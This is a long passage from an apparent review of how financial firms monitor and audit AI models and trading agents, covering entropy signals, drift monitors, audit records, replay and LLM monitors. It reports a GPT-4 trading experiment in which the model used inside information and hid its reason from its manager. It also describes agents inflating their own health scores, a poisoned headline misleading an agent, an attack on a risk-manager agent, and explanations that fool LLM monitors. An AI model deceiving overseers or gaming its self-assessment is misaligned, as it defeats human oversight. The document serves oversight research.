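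*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) found that spectral entropy rose as a failure approached. The study examined models that reconstruct a solid object's surface from a few hundred points on it. Moving the points very slightly along the surface could break the output into hundreds of pieces. As the researchers gradually moved the points from a set that worked to one that failed, the number of pieces jumped suddenly, but the spectral entropy of one activation matrix inside the model rose smoothly, which is the kind of advance signal a monitor needs.

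However, the rise in entropy did not cause the failure. The output stayed broken when Plattner and colleagues pushed the entropy above or below its healthy value by other means, and it recovered when they removed a few specific directions from the activations, which hardly changed the entropy. Their practical repair shrinks the weaker directions relative to the strongest. This lowers the entropy, but the repair works because it suppresses the harmful directions. On a set of household objects, it fixed 98.3% of failures in one model and 84.6% in another. A firm that simply adjusted a system until its entropy looked normal might leave the fault in place.

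The researchers also knew what failure looked like before they chose a measure. They searched 512 places in the network for the one that controlled the failure, then compared several ways of summarising activity there, most of which stayed flat or behaved erratically. A bank would need its own collection of known failures to choose a layer and a measure for its trading agent. Otherwise, it could track thousands of internal numbers and not know which mattered.

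### Models that learn from their own output

Decay is easier to study in a model that trains on its own output. Suppose a bank retrains a language model every year on reports the previous version wrote. Each version tends to produce fewer unusual phrases and cases than the one before, so the next has fewer to learn from. Zhang traced this process in a small language model trained on simple stories. The planned share of machine-written text in its training data rose from zero to 100% over successive rounds, or generations.

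Zhang tracked two quantities on 2,000 fixed prompts. "Anchor entropy", a form of output entropy, is the average entropy of the model's predictions. Representation drift is how far the average activations in the second-to-last layer have moved since the previous generation. Only representation drift uses the model's internal state. Zhang compared both with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

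The warning came when anchor entropy fell below half its starting value or, in unclear cases, when either entropy or drift signalled a contraction. Collapse meant that perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and never recovered. In all five runs the warning came before collapse, typically in generation 4, with collapse in generation 6.

Much of this lead time comes from the choice of thresholds. Zhang also ran the experiment on GPT-2, an older and larger OpenAI model, with these results:

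| Generation | Anchor entropy | Share of starting value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 100% | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 76% | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 61% | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 50.1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 27% | 102.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 25% | 130.0 |

Under Zhang's rules, entropy gives a warning in generation 4 and perplexity shows a collapse in generation 7. But perplexity had already doubled from its lowest value by generation 4, so a firm that set an alert for a doubling would have learned of the problem as early as it would have from entropy.

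Entropy began to fall earlier, while perplexity was still improving, but it also fell in a healthy run. When Zhang limited the share of machine-written text, entropy dropped to 72% of its starting value by generation 4, lower than in generation 2 of the failing run, yet perplexity stayed near 20 to the end. In a third run, where 10% of the training text was always real, entropy fell to 49% of its starting value. This was below Zhang's warning threshold, but the model never collapsed and its entropy later recovered, so the warning was a false alarm.

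Late detection can still make a model harder to repair. Zhang tried to repair four generations of one failing model with a little extra training on text that was 0.5% real. The perplexity after repair was 64 for generation 2, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. With 10% real text and four times as much training, all four recovered to between 37 and 41. Repair became harder only from generation 6, when collapse was typically already visible, although Zhang presents the result as evidence of hidden decline before that point.

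Zhang then used entropy to control the training, reducing the share of machine-written text whenever entropy fell. This prevented collapse in every run and gave a final perplexity of 11.9. But shuffling the same schedule at random gave 11.6, and holding the share constant at 27%, the controller's average, gave 10.9. The benefit evidently came from using less machine-written text, not from using entropy to time the reductions. Zhang replies that a firm would not know the best constant share in advance, and that a controller could adapt if the quality of the data changed. That is plausible, but the language experiments could not show this advantage because they used a stable setting.

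### A health score for agents

An agent can also change without retraining, because its notes and stored files build up. Liu's proposal is aimed at this problem. It starts from an "Intelligence Entropy Principle", under which an agent system's disorder S grows exponentially unless something opposes it:

S(t) = S₀ e^(αt/C)

Here S₀ is the initial disorder, α is the growth rate and C is the model's capability score, between 0 and 1. At a growth rate of 5% a day, disorder doubles about every 14 days if C is 1 and about every seven if C is 0.5. Disorder shrinks if corrective measures remove it at a rate γ greater than α/C.

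The last result follows directly from the assumption of exponential growth, so it depends on whether real systems behave that way. Liu's evidence includes a rise in response time from 12.9 to 186.8 seconds over 33.6 days of operation, but both an exponential curve and a straight line fit those two figures. S is not an entropy in Shannon's sense, because Liu defines no probability distribution for it. Liu borrows the idea from thermodynamics and describes the result as an engineering principle, not a physical law.

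Liu approximates disorder with a health score called the Trust Margin, a weighted sum of 11 factors in which higher is better. Six of them, with a combined weight of 0.6, come from system measurements, such as how much of its context (the text it can consider at once) the agent has used, how often its tool calls succeed and whether its memory is consistent. The other five, with a combined weight of 0.4, are the model's ratings of itself on qualities such as logic and obedience to instructions. The score draws on the agent's working state but not on the model's activations.

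The self-ratings are a serious weakness. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, an agent that always gives itself full marks can't score below 0.4, even if all six measured factors fall to zero. Liu's own scale shows what follows from this:

| Trust Margin | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Safe | Normal operation |
| 0.4–0.7 | Observation | Check more often |
| 0.2–0.4 | Warning | Intervene and restrict new tasks |
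| Below 0.2 | Meltdown | Freeze the system |

An overconfident agent would never fall into either of the two levels at which the system acts, even though a malfunctioning agent should be expected to be overconfident.

The main evidence for the score is one event on 6 June 2026. Liu reports that the Trust Margin fell to 0.535 while conventional indicators looked normal, and that this "yellow warning" triggered an intervention before the system failed. On the scale above, 0.535 belongs to the observation level, which calls only for more frequent checks. But an appendix gives different thresholds, with a warning below 0.60 and a red alert below 0.50. Because the two sets of thresholds conflict, it is hard to know what the score predicted.

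A single event also cannot show how often the score falls when nothing is wrong. It is unclear whether a firm would need the score. Over the same 33.6 days, the agents' database grew from about 10 MB to 762 MB and response times rose more than fourteenfold, both of which ordinary alerts on file size and response time could have caught. Liu also cites about 100,000 controlled experiments, but these tested whether messages between agents arrived, not whether the Trust Margin predicts failure.

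Liu acknowledges that the weights are subjective and that all the tests used one software platform. Several of the components are still sensible to monitor. A firm with a trading agent could track failed tool calls, contradictory notes and the space left in the agent's context. It would learn more from separate figures than from a weighted total, because a total of 0.6 could mean either a corrupt memory or merely a full context.

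### Capacity and load

*Inference Headroom Ratio* (Reinertsen, 2026) also tries to measure how close a system is to failing before its accuracy falls. The ratio is C / (U + K), where C is the system's capacity to draw sound conclusions, U is the uncertainty of its environment and K is the burden of constraints, such as infrequent retraining. A ratio below 1 means the demands on the system exceed its capacity.

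The tests are simulations in which Reinertsen set all three quantities. In the main one, capacity was always 1, and each of 400 trials drew random values for U and K. A formula turned these values into an accuracy:

accuracy = 0.96 − 0.22U − 0.18K − 0.28UK + noise

Accuracy below 74% counted as a collapse. The chance of collapse was 50% at a ratio of about 1.19, which Reinertsen presents as an estimated critical threshold.

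This number follows from the formula. When U = 0.50 and K = 0.34, the ratio is 1.19 and the formula gives an accuracy of 74.1%, almost exactly the level that defines a collapse. If Reinertsen had set that level at 70%, the threshold would have been about 1.03 for the same mix of U and K. Reinertsen anticipates the objection that the result was built in and replies that the formula does not by itself imply such a sharp transition. But a fixed cut-off with only a little noise will normally produce one.

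In another simulation, a controller raised capacity whenever the ratio fell. The share of collapses dropped from 79.4% to 58.7%, a fall of 20.7 percentage points. The paper reports a fall of 26.1 points, but 26.1% is the relative reduction. The accuracy formula doesn't contain capacity, so this simulation seems to have taken the risk of collapse from the curve fitted earlier. At the controlled system's average ratio of 1.14, that curve gives 58.6%, close to the reported average of 58.4%. If the simulation did use that curve, raising the ratio was bound to reduce collapses.

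Reinertsen accepts that the three quantities generally can't be observed directly and leaves their use in real systems to future work. Until someone explains how to measure a scorecard's capacity in the same units as the economy's uncertainty, a lender can't calculate its model's headroom and can use the ratio only as a way of thinking about risk.

### A monitor designed for financial firms

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a monitoring measure that financial firms could calculate today. It is meant to detect policy drift, a change in how a system turns information into decisions, by examining how decisions change with costs. It does not require access to the system's internals.

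Suppose a trading agent chooses an order size z according to the rule

z = η − θc

where c is the difference between the cost of trading and its average, η is the order size at average cost and θ is the agent's sensitivity to cost. If θ is 0.2 and c is 2, the agent reduces its order by 0.4. Regret is the loss from choosing as if the cost were average. On an objective that penalises both trading costs and departures from η, regret is ½θc², or 0.4 in this case. The cost difference multiplied by the reduction in the order is θc², or 0.8, exactly twice the regret.

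Averaged over many orders, that product is the negative of the covariance between costs and decisions. A firm can therefore estimate average regret as half this figure, using only records of costs and orders. The factor of one half holds for simple proportional rules like this one, but the full figure is still an upper limit on regret for any system that minimises a cost of this general form. A rise in regret means that the agent's decisions now depend more on costs than they did when the firm approved it, which doesn't necessarily make them worse.

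The passive version of the monitor uses only these records. The replay version also reruns each decision at several other costs, with all other inputs unchanged. Aldridge and Krawciw tested both on a simulated trader whose sensitivity to cost rose from 0.2 to 1.2 after 300 periods. Its orders stayed within a hard limit throughout, so a limit check would not have detected the change.

| | Passive | Replay |
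|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Average after the change | 0.413 | 0.502 |
| Alarm level | 0.445 | 0.251 |
| Delay before the alarm | 55 periods | 7 periods |

If each period were a trading day, the passive version would take 11 weeks to detect a sixfold change in behaviour. Its average stayed below its alarm level even after the change, so only a chance peak could set off the alarm. The replay version is faster because it compares two versions of the same decision, which cancels out the other influences on each order. Neither version gave a false alarm in 100 periods set aside for checking. Over repeated simulations with various settings, the replay version took 4 to 11 periods on average to detect the change, and the passive version took about three times as long.

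In a second simulation, a retrained payment-fraud model starts to treat 30% of customers as riskier for no good reason, and the bank adjusts the cut-off to keep the overall blocking rate the same. The share of legitimate payments blocked rises from 11% to 25% in the affected group and falls to 5% among other customers. The usual totals, the overall blocking rate and fraud losses, barely move, so neither triggers an alarm.

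Total regret didn't trigger an alarm either, but the ratio of regret to covariance did, after 13 batches of 1,000 payments. This ratio is high when the model's errors are close calls and falls when the model is confidently wrong. Here it dropped from 0.769 to 0.745. With a weaker bias, the monitor detected 83% of the changes. It works without anyone specifying which group to check, which helps when a firm has not thought to compare that group. However, it requires payments to be labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, so a real bank would have to wait weeks for disputes.

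All this evidence comes from simulated systems that followed simple, known rules. The method assumes that a system makes decisions by minimising a cost function, and a trading agent built on a language model may not do so. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the replay version can detect a system that breaks this assumption, because its responses will not follow the required pattern. The firm would then know that the method is unsuitable, but it would still need another way to judge the agent.

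Aldridge and Krawciw also come closest to proposing an internal-entropy measure for finance. Criminals can learn how a fraud model scores payments by trying variations and seeing which get through, so Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a kill switch based on a signal that criminals can't see. The signal could be, for example, the entropy of the model's raw scores before they become a decision, or the distance between a payment's internal representation and the centre of the representations from approved data. When the signal falls below a threshold, the payment goes to a person for review.

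This rule works backwards for both examples. Low entropy means the model is certain, and a short distance means the payment is typical, so a switch that sends low values to reviewers would pick out the most ordinary payments and let the strangest ones through. The rule would make sense for a measure of confidence, which falls as the model becomes less sure. If the model only chooses between fraud and no fraud, entropy would also hide little from criminals, because the fraud probability determines it. The paper's numerical examples do not include this switch.

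### Measures that look inside

Only some of these measures use a system's internal state, and fewer still are entropies.

| Measure | Calculated from | Internal metric? | Shannon entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | Activations | Yes | Yes |
| Representation drift | Activations of successive versions | Yes | No |
| Anchor entropy | Probabilities of next tokens | No | Yes |
| Trust Margin | System measurements and self-ratings | Partly | No |
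| Inference Headroom Ratio | Three assumed quantities | No | No |
| Cost–decision covariance | Costs and decisions | No | No |
| Hidden fraud signal | Raw scores or internal representations | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |

Spectral entropy is the only one of these metrics that clearly measures disorder inside the system. The evidence for it comes from arithmetic puzzles and 3D shapes. The covariance of costs and decisions has the best evidence for financial use, but it doesn't measure anything inside the system.

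Even an accurate measurement of a model's internals can be hard to interpret, because models that behave alike may work differently. Out-Law's *UK researchers seek 'fail safes' for AI in financial services* reports that a Bank of England staff working paper found that deep-learning models could make similar predictions but give substantially different explanations for them. Small or even arbitrary changes to a model could produce the difference. This supports the claim that a firm can't learn everything about a model from its outputs. It also suggests that internal measures will produce false alarms, because routine retraining could change how a model works without making its decisions worse.

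The researchers recommend fragility testing, in which developers check how much a model's predictions and explanations vary. They also suggest building many competing models and using only those that vary little. A firm could test an internal measure in a similar way by training the same credit network 20 times from different random starting points and calculating the spectral entropy of each. If the 20 networks predict defaults equally well but their effective dimensions range from 15 to 30, a later change from 22 to 18 is not a reason to stop lending.

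### Proposals to regulators

In its 2026 consultation, the FSB asked whether its recommended practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI, which gave supporters of measuring internal disorder a chance to argue for it. The FSB lists about 120 respondents. A partial search of their responses found no proposal to monitor entropy or internal disorder.

Some respondents wanted firmer controls on what systems do. Veritas Core's *Response to Consultation* argues that software can bypass other software, so hardware should block unauthorised actions. MSP Advisory objects to the FSB's concession that performance thresholds may be harder to set in advance for agents. It compares an agent to a trading desk, which would not get a wider limit just because it could not state its limits in advance. AnimusLab's *Response to Consultation* asks the FSB to separate the risk that a model is inaccurate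 from the risk that an agent has too much authority. Devin's *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices* (2026) focuses on evidence about individual decisions.

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee received 84 written submissions for its inquiry into AI in finance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). A keyword search of this evidence also found no entropy proposal, though it was not exhaustive. For automated trading, UK Finance's *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (2025) lists ongoing monitoring, human oversight, annual validation, pre-trade checks, kill switches, user training and control over model updates. Senyo's *Consultation response AI in financial services*, a separate submission to policymakers, proposes that the Treasury and the FCA develop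 technology that blocks rule-breaking trades in real time.

Supervisors have also concentrated on behaviour and results. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes the PRA's approach as flexible and focused on outcomes. Computer Weekly reported from a speech by the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden that the Bank is exploring kill switches that could halt trading if AI models go wrong. Supervisors may have had little else to consider. Liu's paper dates from June 2026, and Aldridge and Krawciw published theirs in November, four months after the FSB's consultation closed.

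## The case for records, replay and outside evidence

A PSI, an entropy value or a health score summarises a batch of decisions or the state of a system, so it is little help to an auditor who wants to know why an agent bought a stock last Tuesday. It does not show which news story the agent had read, which version of the model was running or who approved the order. Auditors therefore want firms to keep records that the system cannot change, and to test past decisions by running them again.

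Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this case in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents built on language models. They argue that older rules on trading systems assume that someone has written down the logic of each decision, that the firm's books hold all of the system's memory, and that an approved version does the same thing with the same inputs until someone changes it. These assumptions don't hold for an agent, which writes a free-text reason that may not be the real one, keeps a memory outside the firm's books, and may give a different answer when run again on the same inputs. For firms that use an agent, the survey proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone.

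### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as an auditor ranks evidence about a company, where the managers' own statements count for least.

| Evidence, weakest first | Example for a trading agent |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its stated reason and confidence |
| Internal records | The firm's logs of orders, tool calls and memory |
| Re-performance and stress tests | Running the decision again, with the same or altered inputs |
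| Model inspection | Measurements of the model's internal activity |
| External confirmation | Records from the exchange, the broker or a public blockchain |

Whether a record counts as outside evidence depends on who controls it. If an agent can rewrite a log afterwards, the log counts as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

The ranking orders evidence by reliability, not relevance. A broker's statement is strong proof that the firm bought 800 shares, but it doesn't show why, so the firm needs evidence from several levels of the ranking for the same decision.

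### Following one trade through the records

The survey illustrates this with a fictional trade in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss prompts a review. Ren and colleagues list ten signals that a firm could record, from the most to the least common in the research they reviewed.

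| Signal | What it shows about the Nvidia trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent expected a rise and stated 90% confidence |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline arrived on Day 1, but the source feed does not contain it |
| Model version and configuration | Which model and instructions produced each order |
| Messages between agents | An analyst agent passed the belief to a trader agent |
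| Evaluation over time | Past calls with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
| State and memory | The agent stored the belief on Day 1 and used it on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The Day 5 order rested on that belief and passed a check of the agent's mandate |
| Human intervention | The head of the desk approved the Day 5 order |
| External records | The broker shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's memory shows 3,000 |
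| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent still buys, with and without the headline |

The Day 5 order stayed within a 3,000-share limit and a person approved it, so neither safeguard caught the problem, but a reviewer can find it in the records. The reviewer traces the order back to the stored belief, then to the headline behind it, and finds that the news supplier never published that headline. The reviewer then identifies every order that used the belief, namely the purchases on Days 3 and 5 but not a bond trade on Day 4. The broker's statement shows a separate error in the agent's memory, because only 800 of the last 1,000 shares were bought. Without the memory log, the reviewer could not connect the false headline to the two orders.

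Ren and colleagues consider five of the signals essential for reconstructing a decision: inputs, reasoning, model version, the link from order to intent, and human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded all five, and the most complete recorded three. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, so some of the codes may be wrong. The review also covered published research, and a bank's own logs may be more complete.

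One design in the survey suggests how a firm could produce records that an agent can't alter. Hui Gong, Michail Samawi and Francesca Medda allow the agent only to propose an order in a fixed format. Ordinary software then checks the mandate and approvals and issues a one-time permit for that exact trade. In a test with 36 unauthorised trades, an agent with direct access accepted all of them, an agent with the rules in its instructions accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none. The record proves that the firm authorised the trade but doesn't explain the agent's reasons for proposing it.

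### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation is the least trustworthy record of its behaviour, though it is the easiest to collect. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn in which GPT-4 played a stock trader who needed better results and had inside information about a company. In most runs it traded on that information, and it usually hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager. A reviewer who relied on those reports would have accepted a false account.

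A model's explanation can also contradict the order it submits. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated market in which software checks every order against fixed rules. In one case, a DeepSeek model wrote that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the daily limit of 10%. It then submitted an order to sell at that price and described the order as compliant, but the software rejected it.

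An agent's explanations are still useful as claims to test. If the agent says it bought because of the Nvidia headline, the firm can rerun the decision without the headline. If the agent still buys, the headline was not the deciding factor.

### Running a decision again

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes two ways to rerun an agent's decision. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and may receive current prices instead of the original ones. In a controlled replay, the firm supplies the stored tool responses, so any change comes from the agent or its software. However, if the agent makes a tool call that it didn't make the first time, there is no stored response to supply.

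Replay is most useful when the same inputs reliably produce the same output. *LLM Output Drift*, the study mentioned earlier for its consistent small models, tested this with 480 runs of five language models. The models answered questions about bank filings, wrote database queries and drafted client summaries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. These are the shares of identical outputs at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness:

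| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The evidence is too limited to support the study's conclusion that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit regulated work and a model with 120 billion does not. The study tested only one model of the largest size, on a cloud service, and counted any difference in wording as a failure. Sixteen runs can also miss a rare deviation, just as ten samples can when a firm estimates semantic entropy.

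### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the token with the highest score. The scores come from long sums, and computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

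Rounding makes results unpredictable when it combines with changes in server load. Rounding alone doesn't, since a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time it repeats one multiplication on the same data, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company, explains. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the post's main conclusion, that suppliers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. A different batch size can change the order of addition, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains, and this can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The same prompt may therefore produce "buy" when the server is quiet and "hold" when it is busy, and every later token then builds on that choice.

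This explanation suggests that how a supplier runs a model matters as well as the model's size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, a small model, at temperature zero. The output was the same in batches of 32 and 128 as when the prompt ran alone, but in a batch of eight it differed starting at the 58th token. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct outputs in about 9% of runs and GPT-4o mini in about 24%.

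A firm that runs its own model can largely fix the problem. More precise arithmetic nearly removes the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size also works, but is slower. A forum summary of the Thinking Machines post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, cites a task that took 42 seconds instead of 26.

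A firm that rents a model has less control. Some reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, don't accept a temperature of zero, so *M-GATE* (2026) had to leave the setting out for them. DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent R1 the same question twice, R1 gave the same correct answer with different workings.

Differences between repeated runs may be harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), models wrote the same program 50 times. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 produced six versions of one program, but all six kept the tests it had been asked to preserve. An auditor should therefore decide in advance which differences matter. For a trading agent, a change in order size matters, but a changed adjective in its reasoning probably doesn't.

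### The same decision by a different route

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 made-up cases three times. Half of the cases involved assessing suspicious transactions, and half involved dealing with faulty financial data. The models ran with their suppliers' usual settings, not at temperature zero. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for a case.

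| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Sonnet looked up how staff had fixed similar faults. In one of three runs, its search term found nothing, while in the other two it found a note about 50 earlier cases. Sonnet passed the case to a person in all three runs, but it based that decision on less evidence when the search found nothing.

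The number of runs also affects the result. If an agent chooses "buy" 90% of the time and "hold" 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. Two suppliers that report "full agreement" can't be compared unless they used the same number of runs.

Agreement between repeated runs does not prove that their records are complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the logs of 48 runs, then deleted all the tool calls. The repeats still agreed perfectly because every log had lost the same entries. A check for required tools caught half of the deletions, and comparing the logs with a second record, written as each tool finished, caught them all. But the same program produced both records, so the comparison would have missed a fault that affected both, which is a good reason to want a broker's statement as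 well.

Agreement between runs doesn't make a decision right either. In the same study, a small Granite model had to escalate any accounting difference of $10 or more, but it failed to escalate a difference of $20 in all three runs. Khatchadourian also compared two automatic gatekeepers that allow, block or refer a banking agent's actions. The more consistent one repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time but followed the bank's rules in only 54.5% of its answers. The other repeated its verdicts 93.1% of the time and followed the rules in 82.6% of its answers.

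### Finding where a failure began

Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with complete records. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failed attempts by 127 teams of AI agents to answer general research questions. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same agent and step from the logs.

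| | Best method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | 53.5% | 20.6% |
| Decisive step | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked best for finding the step. Even the best accuracy at finding the step was barely better than chance, and every method's accuracy on that task fell close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

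Newer methods do better, but even the best of these misses the decisive step about half the time. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports identifying the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the decisive step in 50.0%. *FALAT* (2026) finds the step in 46.0% of runs by automatically designed teams and 29.1% of runs by a team that people designed. On another collection of failures, the method in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) finds the step in 28 to 31% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for a language model that simply reads the log.

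Some of this progress may be illusory. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the marked step can distort the scores. For example, if the decisive mistake usually comes early, a method can score well by always guessing an early step. The paper also cites researchers who doubt that a single decisive step always exists. In the Nvidia example, someone altered a headline, one agent believed it, another acted on it and a person approved the order. Correcting any one of these steps might have prevented the Day 5 purchase.

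*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out faulty tests, data and permissions before they blame an agent, and to record a cause as unresolved if the evidence fits several. A bank may find this advice hard to accept after a large loss, but a wrong diagnosis can add to the losses, as it did at Knight Capital when staff blamed the new code and removed it.

### Language models as monitors

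People can't read every record, so a firm may want a language model to do it. Luo and colleagues tested how well four models detected market manipulation in 900 simulated trading records, half of them manipulative. The manipulation included wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity, and spoofing, in which someone places large orders and cancels them. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of manipulation caught.

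| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% |
| Fixed rules | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% |

Logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, scored highest by a wide margin. Because half of the records were manipulative, a monitor that flagged every record would have scored 67%, higher than two of the four language models.

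The comparison somewhat favours logistic regression, which learned from 900 other labelled records generated by the same software, while the language models received no examples. Its 100% score on two of the five patterns suggests that it may have learned quirks of the simulation that real manipulators would not share. But the fixed rules needed no training either, and they did about as well as the best language model.

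Some of the language models' success also came from clues that a real market would not provide. When Luo and colleagues replaced account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones, F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. The scores above are from the tests with neutral names.

Manipulation is also much rarer in practice than in this test. At Claude Fable's error rates in the test, a firm that checked 10,000 orders, 100 of them manipulative, would catch about 75 of those 100 but raise roughly 2,500 false alarms.

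An agent's explanation can also mislead the monitor checking it. Luo and colleagues showed four models 128 orders that broke the simulation's rules. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it saw only the order and the rules, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. When instructed to check the rules explicitly, it accepted 2. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models.

Ren and colleagues still propose using a language model to assist human auditors. Ordinary software would keep the records, run the replays and compare the agent's holdings with the broker's. The assistant could read these results but not change them. It would come from a different model family than the trading agent, cite a record for each finding and leave the conclusion to a person. The proposal is untested, but it would leave ordinary software to do the tasks it does more reliably than a language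 model.

### Cost, privacy and timing

Cost is an obvious objection to keeping so many records, but storage is the smaller part of it. A trading agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day, with half a megabyte per record, produces 250 gigabytes in a year of 250 trading days, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A bank that keeps two kilobytes on each of 20 million daily payments needs about 15 terabytes a year, still a modest amount for a bank.

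Expert time is more expensive. The three experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or 27 minutes on each. A firm can limit review time by checking a random sample. If 5% of an agent's decisions have no sound basis, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing that sample at 27 minutes per decision takes 27 hours, and detecting rarer faults requires a much larger sample.

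Privacy is harder to resolve. A full record of a credit decision includes the applicant's income and debts, and the longer a lender keeps it, the greater the risk that someone might misuse or steal it. The lender can store names separately, restrict access and delete records after a fixed period. But if nobody can alter a record, the lender can't easily correct or erase it when a customer asks, and once the lender has deleted the inputs, it can't replay the decision. Keeping only a hash, a short code computed from the data, doesn't solve this because, as Khatchadourian notes, a hash can show that something has changed but not what it was. According to Ren and colleagues, existing rules on record-keeping don't settle whether a firm has to keep an agent's prompts and memory at all.

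The last objection is that a review comes after the loss. Knight Capital's trading fault lasted about 45 minutes, and even perfect records would only have helped people explain it afterwards. Ren and colleagues accept that firms also need limits and kill switches, which draw on the same records.

Some checks can catch errors before they lead to a loss. In the Nvidia example, comparing the headline with the supplier's feed on Day 1 would have prevented both purchases. A daily comparison with the broker's records would have exposed the missing 200 shares days before the loss, but it would not have exposed the false headline.

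A firm that waits for a loss before investigating can also miss the problem altogether. Ren and colleagues describe an attack by CheolWon Na and colleagues on the risk manager in a team of trading agents. The attack reversed the risk manager's decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible, yet the median loss from a successful attack was zero. Reviewing only losing trades would have missed many of those attacks, while a random sample of all decisions could have included them.

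## Does an alarm mean that decisions have got worse?

Firms can calculate the PSI, output entropy and most other drift measures on the day of a decision because they do not depend on how the decision turns out. The main objection to them is that a lender cares about bad loans, and a measure that uses no information about repayment can rise when lending is sound or stay flat when it is not.

### Two ways for a signal to mislead

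The lender in the earlier example has five score bands, for which its model predicts default rates of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5%. It makes 10,000 loans of £5,000 and loses £3,000 on each default. In one scenario, an advertising campaign brings in safer customers, and people with a given score repay exactly as before. In another, the applicants don't change, but higher living costs raise the default rates to 15, 9, 5, 3 and 1.5%.

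| | Reference year | Safer applicants | Same applicants, more defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of bands 1 to 5 | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% | 4, 10, 34, 30, 22% | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% |
| PSI | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Average output entropy | 0.22 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Predicted defaults | 395 | 266 | 395 |
| Actual defaults | 395 | 266 | 605 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Losses | £1.19 million | £0.80 million | £1.82 million |

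The safer applicants push the PSI above 0.25, the rule-of-thumb threshold for considering a new model. Yet the predictions are right, the model ranks borrowers as well as before, and losses fall by a third. When living costs rise, the PSI is zero, but the lender loses £630,000 more than it expected. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly warn that scorecards for collecting overdue debts can look stable while inflation or interest rates make customers less able to pay.

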